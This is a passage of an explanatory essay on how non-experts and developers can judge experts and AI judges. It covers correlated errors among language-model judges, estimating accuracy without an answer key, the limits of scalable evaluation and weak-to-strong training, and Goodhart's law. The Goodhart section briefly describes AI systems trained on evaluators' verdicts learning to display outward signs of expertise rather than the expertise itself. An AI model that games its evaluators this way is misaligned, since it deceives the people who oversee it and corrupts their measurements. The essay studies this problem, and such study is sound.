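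Differences between models' errors can also be useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, in 12 pairs across 15 tasks. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, about 4 points below the smaller models, which had been trained specially for each task. Training on the smaller models' answers raised the larger models' accuracy by 7.4 points, so they surpassed the smaller ones. They gained most on the tasks where the two models' mistakes had been least alike. That relationship was much weaker, though still significant, once Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

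### Counting experts

A novice can't calibrate experts, but he might still count how many of them take each side. Goldman has a proof that the count can be worthless. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe some hypothesis H. The evidence for H from their agreement depends on how much more likely the agreement is if H is true than if it is false, and that ratio splits into two parts:

P(X and Y believe H | H true) / P(X and Y believe H | H false) = [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

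The first bracket measures how much X's opinion counts as evidence on its own, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If X is a guru and Y a disciple who believes whatever the guru believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y adds nothing, nor would a thousand such disciples. The bracket still equals 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

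For Y's opinion to count, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached his view independently of X, as when two people witness the same event from different places or run separate experiments. Or he may have heard X's reasons, looked for objections that X had not considered, and found that they fail. A novice can sometimes know that scientists work like this without understanding the work itself, but he will seldom know it precisely enough to weigh six experts against four. Goldman concludes that a smaller group of more reliable and more independent experts can outweigh a larger one.

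John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way may presume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that a wholly dependent opinion can have some evidential weight, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the probabilities in the proof measure how much it is rational to believe on given evidence, and Goldman treats them as fixed. But a novice learns something about X when a sensible person decides to follow X. Coady's example is a meteorologist whose forecast many people repeat. They may be poor meteorologists and still be good judges of meteorologists,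 perhaps because they know how her earlier forecasts turned out.

Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be competent, and right 90% of the time, or a fraud, and right half the time. He also thinks a cold day and a mild one are equally likely. When she forecasts cold, he should be 70% confident that the day will be cold. Then a neighbour who knows nothing about weather repeats the forecast. The novice knows that this neighbour would repeat a competent forecaster's forecasts 80% of the time and a fraud's 20% of the time. His confidence in a cold day should rise to 82%, even though the neighbour hasn't looked at the sky. More neighbours who had judged the forecaster independently would raise it further, but never above 90%, because even a competent forecaster is right only 90% of the time.

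Whether this refutes Goldman depends on how one reads his condition. For someone who already knows whether the forecaster is competent, the neighbour is a non-discriminating reflector and adds nothing. But from the point of view of a novice who doesn't know, a true forecast is more likely than a false one to have come from a competent forecaster. The neighbour is therefore more likely to repeat a true forecast, so Goldman's own formula gives her opinion some weight. I think the formula holds, but Goldman's example of the guru makes followers seem less useful than they usually are.

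In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses a similar objection from Jennifer Lackey. A student who copies a classmate's exam answer after judging that she is good at logic lends her answer a little support. Barnett agrees, but argues that a student who copies blindly lends it none. On his account, one opinion depends completely on another when anyone who learned of the second could have predicted the first with certainty.

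This account also covers people who have never copied each other. Barnett imagines that one person tells the sex of chickens by their head movements and that millions of others tell it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the lone judge calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions all used the same method. Each of them looked at the chicken for himself, so a novice who checked only for gurus and rumours would have counted each of their judgments separately.

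### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If several sources are independent, a novice can do much better than count them. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate several observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where clinicians may record the same fact about a patient differently.

With three sources and yes-or-no questions, the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Call 2s − 1 a source's edge, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect source an edge of 1. The agreement formula can then be rewritten for any two independent sources:

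2 × agreement rate − 1 = (edge of one source) × (edge of the other)

Suppose that sources A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of each pair's edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 gives the square of A's edge, 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. B's edge is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so B is right 80% of the time. C's edge is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so C is right 70% of the time.

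The novice has graded three experts without knowing any of the answers, but he has to assume that most of them do better than chance. Sources with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often, because 0.64 has a negative square root as well. Dawid and Skene's full method also handles questions with more than two possible answers. It starts from a provisional set of answers, uses them to estimate each observer's error rates, revises the answers using those rates, and repeats until the figures stop changing significantly.

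Calculating accuracies from agreement rates assumes that the sources are independent. A novice with only three sources can't check this, because some set of three accuracies will fit almost any three agreement rates. With four sources, there are six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so some kinds of dependence will lead to agreement rates that no four accuracies could produce if the sources were independent.

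The novice cannot detect other kinds, however many sources he adds. Suppose that all the sources learned from one textbook, which is right on 80% of questions, and that A, B and C reproduce its answers 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, making independent errors. They will agree with each other exactly as before, so the novice will compute the same accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which are actually the rates at which they follow the textbook. Their real accuracies are 74%, 68% and 62%. His ranking of the three is still correct, but it would go wrong if an expert who is never wrong joined the panel. She would disagree with the textbook on the 20% of questions it gets wrong, so he would rate her at 80%, below A.

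### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

Developers train language models on much the same text, so the models are almost like students who share a textbook. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard.

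On the Stanford questions, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who fall for the same tempting option also make correlated errors. But agreement on a wrong answer misleads an evaluator just as much when a tempting option caused it.

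On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. They checked whether harder questions could explain it and found only a slight effect. If the trend has continued in newer models, developers who switch to more capable judges are getting judges that make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

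*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* expresses the loss as a number of independent judges. If n judges' errors all correlate with each other at r, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. By the same formula, an unlimited supply of such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so less than once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion by theory: as long as judges' errors remain positively correlated, adding judges can't add evidence without limit.

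Choosing judges from different companies gives mixed results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Correctness on individual questions correlated at 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Mixing families therefore helped somewhat, but the 17 models were still worth fewer than three independent voters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities they could not look up. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 by the measures least sensitive to extreme errors, and models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

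In the same experiment, a model's repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around its average answer. An evaluator who averages many of them therefore removes the scatter, but does not correct any error in the model's average.

A majority vote can be less accurate than one of the voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An evaluator without an answer key would not have known which model was best, so he might still reasonably have relied on the vote.

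Some figures in this literature probably exaggerate how much models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three leading models' errors in forecasting 568 events correlated at 0.77, and cited a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and the human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough. Mistakes in an answer key can also inflate the figures, because several models that correctly reject a wrong key will appear to share an error. The study of small models checked for this, flagged 5.5% of its answers as doubtful, and found that removing them made little difference.

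Human modellers have the same difficulty. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined COVID-19 forecast from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had 34% less error than a simple baseline. If the contributing models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the reduction would have been 97%. The shortfall is large, even though teams working mostly from the same case counts could not have been expected to reach the ideal figure.

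How much shared error matters also depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a panel of four models from different families. On 530 mathematics problems, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On 198 difficult science questions they did so six times, though the study discounts two of those cases. In the other four, all in physics or chemistry, the models had relied on the same convention or rule of thumb. A unanimous answer from such a panel is therefore probably right in mathematics, and unanimous errors were few even on the science questions. A person could also treat disagreement as a sign to look more closely, but would get no such warning on the four questions where the models shared a mistake.

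An evaluator can find out how reliably agreement indicates a correct answer by testing sources and judges on questions whose answers he knows independently of them. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and model separately, because a judge that scores one model accurately may overrate another. A few hundred of these questions may be enough to show that two models share many of their errors. The results are much weaker evidence about questions that nobody can check, where the models may share errors that did not appear in the test.

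## Can those who cannot do a task judge it?

The calculations above assumed that an evaluator is equally accurate on every question. In practice, someone who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly might know the answers to 60% of them and guess the other 40%. If he compares a source's answers with his own, he learns how well the source does on the questions he already knows, but nothing about how well it does on the questions he guessed, where he needs help.

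How much this matters depends on whether evaluators can judge answers to questions they could not have answered. Psychologists have tested this ability in people, mostly students, and AI researchers have tested it in language models.

### Unskilled graders

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether anyone has done it well. In their example, someone who can't write a grammatical sentence lacks the knowledge to spot a grammatical mistake. This is the recognition version of the shared-capacity claim, though they limit it to some fields.

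In their first study, Kruger and Dunning asked 65 Cornell undergraduates to rate how funny 30 jokes were, and scored each student by how closely the ratings matched those of professional comedians. Even the comedians did not entirely agree, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one of the eight, whose ratings did not correlate positively with the others'. Each student then estimated their rank among Cornell students at recognising what is funny. The bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th, while the top quarter underestimated themselves somewhat. Across the tests of humour, grammar and logic, the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile and put themselves at the 62nd.

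These figures made the paper famous, but they measure self-knowledge, and a patient choosing a surgeon has to judge someone else's skill. A less famous part of the grammar study comes closer to that problem. Several weeks after the test, Kruger and Dunning invited the best and worst quarters back and gave each student five other students' tests to grade. The worst quarter graded less accurately, and they still overrated their own grammar as much after seeing other people's answers.

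The grading result is a correlation between two abilities, and less accurate grades may still be useful. Kruger and Dunning have somewhat stronger evidence of a causal link. In their last study, they trained students in logical reasoning, and the poor performers became better at recognising how badly they had done. But a short course in logic may also teach people how to check an answer, which is slightly different from teaching them how to find one.

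### How much of the pattern is statistical

Critics have argued since soon after the paper appeared that the self-assessment results are largely an artefact of regression to the mean. Part of any test score is luck, so the bottom quarter on a test includes some people who were just unlucky that day. A researcher who uses the same score both to pick out the poor performers and to calculate how far they overestimate themselves counts their bad luck as overconfidence.

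Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection. They replied that regression alone would make the top quarter underestimate themselves about as much as the bottom quarter overestimate themselves, but the top quarter's errors were much smaller.

That reply works only if people are unbiased on average, and they aren't. The students in the joke study put themselves at the 66th percentile on average, when the true average has to be the 50th. Suppose that every student, skilled or not, had simply answered "66th". The bottom quarter, at the 12th percentile, would have overestimated themselves by 54 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, would have underestimated themselves by 22. The errors are lopsided in just the way Kruger and Dunning describe, although in this example the skilled students know no more about themselves than the unskilled ones do. (The real students knew a little, since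 their estimates correlated with their scores at 0.39.)

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, designed an experiment to separate poor insight from these artefacts. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that asked which of two pieces completed a pattern. They used 48 puzzles to measure each person's skill and a separate 90 to measure performance and self-assessment, so that bad luck on the first set would not be mistaken for overconfidence on the second. After each of the 90 puzzles, participants also rated their confidence in their answer.

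People with insight into their own performance are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. McIntosh and colleagues estimated how much information each person's confidence gave about whether an answer was correct, then divided that by the amount of information the person had shown in solving the puzzles. This ratio, which they call metacognitive efficiency, measures how well people use the information they have.

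Poor performers' confidence carried less information, but their efficiency was no worse than anyone else's. They were also less confident than good performers, as they should have been. The famous pattern came overwhelmingly from differences in performance, not from differences in insight.

Other psychologists do not accept that statistics explain everything. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* says the statistical accounts have been repeatedly debunked as complete explanations, and *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites Kruger and Dunning's grammar and training studies as evidence against regression. This objection seems right, at least for the grading result. Nobody subtracted the graders' own scores from the grades they gave to others, so the artefact has no obvious source. Sorting the graders by test scores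 that partly reflected luck would, if anything, have made the two groups more alike than their scores suggested.

People who see less in a problem still have less to go on, both for solving it and for judging a solution. In the puzzle experiment, though, poor and good solvers made equally good use of what they saw. If that holds for judging in general, a poor solver who gets the missing information elsewhere should be able to judge well without getting better at solving.

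### Giving an AI judge the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran essentially this experiment on language models. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human experts marked each of the 1,200 responses three times, counting a response as wrong if any step was wrong.

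Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one version of the task, a judge was given a question with one right and one wrong response, and had to pick the right one. Sometimes it was also given a reference answer, written either by an expert or by the judge itself. Because every judge had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could look separately at the questions it had got wrong.

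The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Expert's reference, judge had answered correctly | Expert's reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
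| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered wrongly. This is only a correlation, because the same difficulty may make a question hard both to answer and to mark. But when GPT-4o was given an expert's answer, its agreement with the experts on the questions it had failed rose from 0.30 to 0.83. This suggests that GPT-4o had lacked the right answer, not that the responses were especially hard to mark. With a reference, a judge only has to compare two texts, which is much easier than working out what is true.

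When GPT-4o used its own wrong answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts fell to 0.16, lower than with no reference. The other judges didn't benefit from using their own wrong answers in this task either.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers once experts had confirmed them, and 0.69 with answers written by experts. It was 0.21 with answers that experts had deliberately made wrong, and 0.50 with answers to a different question, which the judges apparently ignored. Judges occasionally rejected a wrong reference, but mostly their grades were only as accurate as the reference. Developers can't assume that a reference is correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that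 came with the existing test, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

This falls short of a strict limit. GPT-4o and Llama both did better than chance at judging answers to questions they had got wrong, while Phi 4 did not. Each model had only one attempt at each question, so some of that success may come from questions the judge would have answered correctly on another try. The judges are also models from 2024, and newer ones could answer more of these questions. That would let them mark more answers unaided, but probably not all.

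### Errors that a model could not fix

A more recent experiment used stronger models and a different kind of ability. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) tested whether a model judges badly when it could not have improved an answer by itself.

The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult queries, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. Another model made four flawed versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version, for a total of 2,000 flawed answers. One kind of error swapped cause and effect. Another removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, without which the command would have erased every user. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then revised each flawed answer twice, once with feedback explaining what to fix and once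 without. In 574 cases, only the revision with feedback removed the error, so a judge comparing the two revisions had a clearly correct choice.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged these pairs and had also tried to repair the same flawed answers itself. It chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it had repaired the answer without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had succeeded only with feedback. Qwen3-8B wrote both revisions, so Gemini was not judging its own work.

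Gemini 3 Flash judged less accurately where it could not have fixed the error, but it still chose correctly in most of those cases. The drop does not show that being unable to fix an error caused the worse judgment, because nobody varied what the model could fix, and subtle errors are presumably harder both to fix and to notice.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues got a much worse result with Gemini 3 Flash's own revisions. In the 205 cases where that model, too, had needed feedback, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time. The judge could probably detect more of these errors than that figure suggests. When the researchers showed a judge the original answers beside the flawed copies, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. The 205 cases were about a tenth of the whole set, so a judge that missed nearly half of their errors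 should have preferred the original less often.

The planted error was the only difference between an original and its copy, whereas two full revisions also differ in wording, length and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge favours stylistic changes. Most likely, the judge could detect many of these errors when nothing else distinguished the answers, but overlooked them when there were other differences. A judge's performance therefore depends on the design of the comparison as well as on the judge's ability.

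A weakness of the study is that another model decided which revisions had fixed the error. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on complaints from real conversations (0.24). The study's results for real users, which look even worse for AI judges, are therefore weak evidence.

### What a weak judge can save

If an AI judge is unreliable on hard questions, a developer might use it for most of the marking and pay experts to check a sample. The checked answers would show how far off the judge was, and he could correct its other marks accordingly. This works, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that its savings are limited. If the judge's marks are no more accurate than the answers of the model it is marking, the developer still needs at least half as many expert-checked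 answers as he would without a judge, however many answers the judge marks.

Suppose, for example, that a new model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge marks its answers with 90% accuracy. The most useful judge at that accuracy catches every wrong answer but also rejects some right ones. Out of 100 answers, it rejects 10 wrong ones and 10 right ones. An answer it accepts is certainly right, but one it rejects is as likely to be right as wrong. Because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, it raises one false alarm for every error the developer wants to count.

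The number of checked answers that he needs for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the true marks, which for an answer with probability x of being right is x(1 − x). Without a judge, the variance is

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

With the judge, no uncertainty remains about the 80% of answers it accepts, and the 20% it rejects are coin flips:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05

The developer therefore needs about 56% (0.05 / 0.09) as many checked answers as he otherwise would, or about 560 instead of 1,000. He can have the judge mark more answers to learn exactly how often it rejects one, but this won't show him how often its rejections are correct.

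Most judges with the same accuracy would save less. In the worst case, the judge accepts every answer, so it agrees with the experts on 90% of them, but its marks don't help separate good answers from bad ones.

The general result takes two steps. Dorner and colleagues show first that no unbiased method of combining the two kinds of marks can stretch the checked answers by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

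where ρ is the correlation between the true marks and the judge's marks. They then show that ρ² cannot be more than one half if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The factor therefore cannot be more than 2. (In the example, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8.) On a standard test of general knowledge, they found that real savings stayed below this limit, often well below it, except when leading models judged a far weaker one.

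A developer who skips the expert checks can get the wrong ranking as well as the wrong scores. Suppose he uses a judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and tests several models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers counts as an error, so the best model ranks last.

This is the only strict limit among the findings in this section, and it holds only under certain conditions. The marks must be simply right or wrong, the developer must choose the answers to check at random, and judging must be about as hard as the task. (Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities.) When judging is easier, as when checking a factorization by multiplying the two proposed factors, the judge can be more accurate than the model and save more checking. If it makes half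 as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which an evaluator who was right 60% of the time could identify the better of two sources without any checked answers. That evaluator could assume that his errors were independent of the sources' errors. The developer here assumes nothing about how the judge's errors relate to the model's, so he needs checked answers to find out. On questions that no expert can answer, he has no checked answers, so doubling them doesn't help.

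### Learning from a weaker teacher

If a judge's verdicts are used only as grades, its mistakes remain in them, but another model trained on those verdicts can sometimes end up more accurate than the verdicts were. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, after experiments that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained a small model on correct answers to a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, errors included. In the most extreme pairing, the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the student was GPT-4. The students consistently outperformed their teachers. After a change to the training let GPT-4 keep its own answer when it was confident that the label was wrong, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting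 which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what developers need it for.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 78%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher's accuracy recovers 0%.

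A student can learn the right answer from a teacher who sometimes gets it wrong, as long as the errors don't follow a pattern the student can learn. Suppose a tired doctor labels photographs of moles as harmless or dangerous and gets about 80 in 100 right. Fifteen of his errors are slips that could have happened with any photograph. The other five are all pictures of one rare, pale kind of cancer, which he always labels harmless. A student trained on thousands of his labels can't predict the slips, so the best it can do is learn the usual label for each kind of mole. That label is right for every kind except the pale cancer, which the student also learns to call harmless. The student ends up right about 95 times in 100. If the ceiling is 100, it has recovered 75% of the gap between the doctor's accuracy and the ceiling.

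So a student can correct its teacher's random errors, but it tends to copy errors that follow a pattern it can learn. It also has to recognise what the dangerous moles have in common. A large model already trained on a great deal of other material may be able to do this, and the labels then serve mainly to pick out which of the distinctions it can already draw is relevant. If training goes on too long, though, a large student may also begin to fit the random errors, and Burns and colleagues saw accuracy decline in this way on some tasks.

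The student's prior knowledge can also protect it from a systematic error in the doctor's labels. If it has learnt elsewhere that pale lesions can be cancers, it may resist labels that contradict this. Letting the student keep its confident answers strengthens this resistance, whether those answers are right or wrong.

In Goel and colleagues' training experiment, larger models gained most from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own, a correlation that fits this account fairly well. These experiments show that a student can surpass its teacher, but not that it will on a new task. Nobody has shown that it must recover any particular share of the gap.

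A developer also cannot measure the share recovered without correct answers, because both the student's accuracy and the ceiling depend on them. Burns and colleagues had an answer key that they withheld from the student, as did Goel and colleagues. Someone training a model on questions that nobody can answer can only compare the student with its teacher. In the doctor's case, a student that copied all his errors would agree with him on every photograph, while the better student would agree on 85 in 100. Without biopsies, he could not tell whether the 15 disagreements were his mistakes or the student's.

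## Goodhart's law and the outward signs of expertise

In most of the examples so far, a source's errors had nothing to do with how anyone judged it. The tired doctor did not mislabel pale cancers to please his student. But people who sell advice usually learn what their customers look for, and developers train AI systems on evaluators' verdicts. This leads to another argument for the shared-capacity claim:

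1. A novice can't perceive expertise, so he judges sources by some outward sign of it, such as confidence or fluent answers.
2. When many evaluators rely on the same sign, sources that display it get more patients, higher fees or, if they are AI systems, more reward in training.
3. The sign is often cheaper to acquire than the expertise.
4. So sources with the sign but not the expertise multiply, until the sign tells the evaluator little or nothing.
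5. Any other sign he turns to will go the same way.
6. Therefore only an evaluator who perceives the expertise itself is safe.

Step 4 can make a sign of expertise much less reliable even while the sign still has some value. Pretenders took away most of the value of the earlier consistency test by rehearsing for it, and if passing the test brings in patients, more people will pretend. If 90% of real doctors and 80% of pretenders pass, 53% of those who pass are real doctors when the two groups are equally large, but only 36% are when there are two pretenders for every real doctor.

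### Four ways for a sign to fail

The argument applies Goodhart's law to experts. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later.

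Goodhart's sentence does not mention cheating, and a sign can fail without it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law, which often occur together. Applied to the choice of an expert, they look like this:

- Regressional: a sign reflects skill and other things too, so anyone who selects for the sign also selects for the other things. The surgeon with the best reviews in the city is probably good, but he has probably also been lucky in his reviewers.
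- Extremal: a sign tracks skill over the usual range and stops tracking it beyond that. A doctor who spends twenty minutes with each patient may be more careful than one who spends five, but a doctor who can spare three hours for everyone probably has hardly any patients.
- Causal: someone produces the sign in a way that does not produce the skill. A hospital notices that its best surgeons speak at conferences, so it pays the others to speak at conferences, and their surgery stays as it was.
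- Adversarial: candidates who know which sign evaluators use arrange to display it. An expert witness hires a coach who teaches him to sound certain.

The adversarial variant is the closest to the argument above, and the only one that requires someone to exploit the sign for his own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. An evaluator whose sources are all honest still has to deal with the other three variants.

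Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, assumes that the evaluator can correct for this variant with Bayes' rule, and so calls it the easiest to beat. A worked example shows that both claims are right.

### The best-looking of a thousand candidates

Suppose that an evaluator must choose one of 1,000 candidates, and that all he can see is

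sign = skill + show

where skill and show are independent and both follow a bell curve. He picks the candidate with the highest sign. For this case, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much skill to expect. With everything measured from the average candidate, it is

expected skill = sign × variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of show)

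The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the sign is the sum of skill and show, and the two vary equally and independently, its standard deviation is √2 times that of skill. The candidate with the highest sign is then on average 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 skill standard deviations above the mean sign. Half of that is skill, so the candidate is about 2.3 standard deviations above average in skill. This is a very good result for an evaluator who can't tell skill from show, compared with 3.24 for one who can see skill directly.

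If show has nine times the variance of skill, the winner's sign averages 3.24 × √10 = 10.2, but only a tenth of that is skill. His expected skill falls to about 1.0, which about one candidate in six exceeds. To raise it back to 2.3 using this sign, the evaluator would have to choose from more than a trillion candidates.

An evaluator who knows the two variances can use Bayes' rule to work out the 1.0 in advance, so he won't expect too much of the winner. But he still can't tell which of the thousand is the most skilled.

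In this example a larger field of candidates always helps, if only a little, but that result depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap is extremely large; harm is more likely when the tails are long.

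A crude model of a long tail illustrates why. Suppose again that skill and show vary equally, but that one candidate in a thousand is a charlatan of average skill whose show far exceeds everyone else's. If the evaluator picks the best-looking of 100 candidates, there will usually be no charlatan among them, and the winner's expected skill is 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a charlatan, and the winner's expected skill falls to 0.8. With 10,000, the evaluator is practically certain to choose a charlatan, so the winner's expected skill is close to zero.

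The evaluator can avoid most of this by selecting less hard. *Embedded Agency* explains that typical outputs avoid the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, but trying too hard for the best output leads outside the typical range. If the evaluator picks at random from the best-looking tenth of the 10,000 candidates, his chance of getting a charlatan is only about 1%, and the expected skill is about 1.2. He gives up the chance of getting the very best candidate, but he needs no additional insight into skill.

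### When candidates can buy the sign

So far, none of these candidates has tried to look better than he is. Suppose they can now buy show, for instance by paying for coaching. If they all buy the same amount, the ranking stays the same and they have wasted their money. If they buy different amounts for reasons unrelated to skill, such as wealth, the variance of show rises and the evaluator moves from the 2.3 case towards the 1.0 case.

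He does worse if the less skilled buy more, and they have reason to. A good surgeon already has patients and little free time, while a bad one has more to gain and an empty diary. Say that for every point of skill that one candidate lacks compared with another, he buys b points more show. With equal variances to begin with, the winner's expected skill becomes

3.24 × (1 − b) / √((1 − b)² + 1)

With b = 0, this is the original 2.3. If candidates make up for half of what they lack (b = 0.5), it falls to 1.4. If they make up for all of it (b = 1), the sign carries no information about skill, and the candidate who looks best is of average skill. If they overcompensate (b > 1), that candidate is worse than average, and the evaluator would do better choosing at random.

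The formula also covers signs that are easier for skilled people to acquire. A good surgeon, for example, might prepare for a difficult practical exam in a week, while a bad one would need a year. Skilled candidates then acquire more of the sign. If b is −1, the expected skill of the winner rises to 2.9, so competition for the sign has made it a better guide. Whether pressure ruins a sign therefore depends on whether the sign is easier to acquire for those who have the skill or for those who lack it. Step 5 of the argument would follow only if pressure always ruined signs, but step 3 states only that it often does.

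### Witnesses, dentists and others who sell advice

Easily faked signs of expertise are likely to appear in court, because jurors seldom know the subject and both sides pay for experts. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert has already thought through her opponent's points, but he considers them a much weaker sign than having an answer at all. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide where it commands high prices. Brewer wrote that the sophists of ancient Greece were prominent in the trade in demeanour, and that this trade remains robust in adversarial legal systems.

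A lawyer can get favorable testimony without coaching an expert. Suppose that 10% of the experts in a field sincerely hold a mistaken view that would help the lawyer's client. A lawyer who interviews 22 experts has a 90% chance of finding at least one who holds it. The jury then hears one honest expert on each side and, because it doesn't know about the other 21 interviews, the field looks evenly split.

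Interests can also bias an expert's opinion after someone hires her. Goldman points out that a witness who works regularly for the defence has a financial reason to testify strongly, because her reputation with future clients depends on it. She may do this without lying, since interests can distort what people sincerely believe. If a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in her rival, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the rival more. Evidence of bias is often easier to find than evidence of competence, since even a juror who can't follow a chemical analysis can understand who paid for it.

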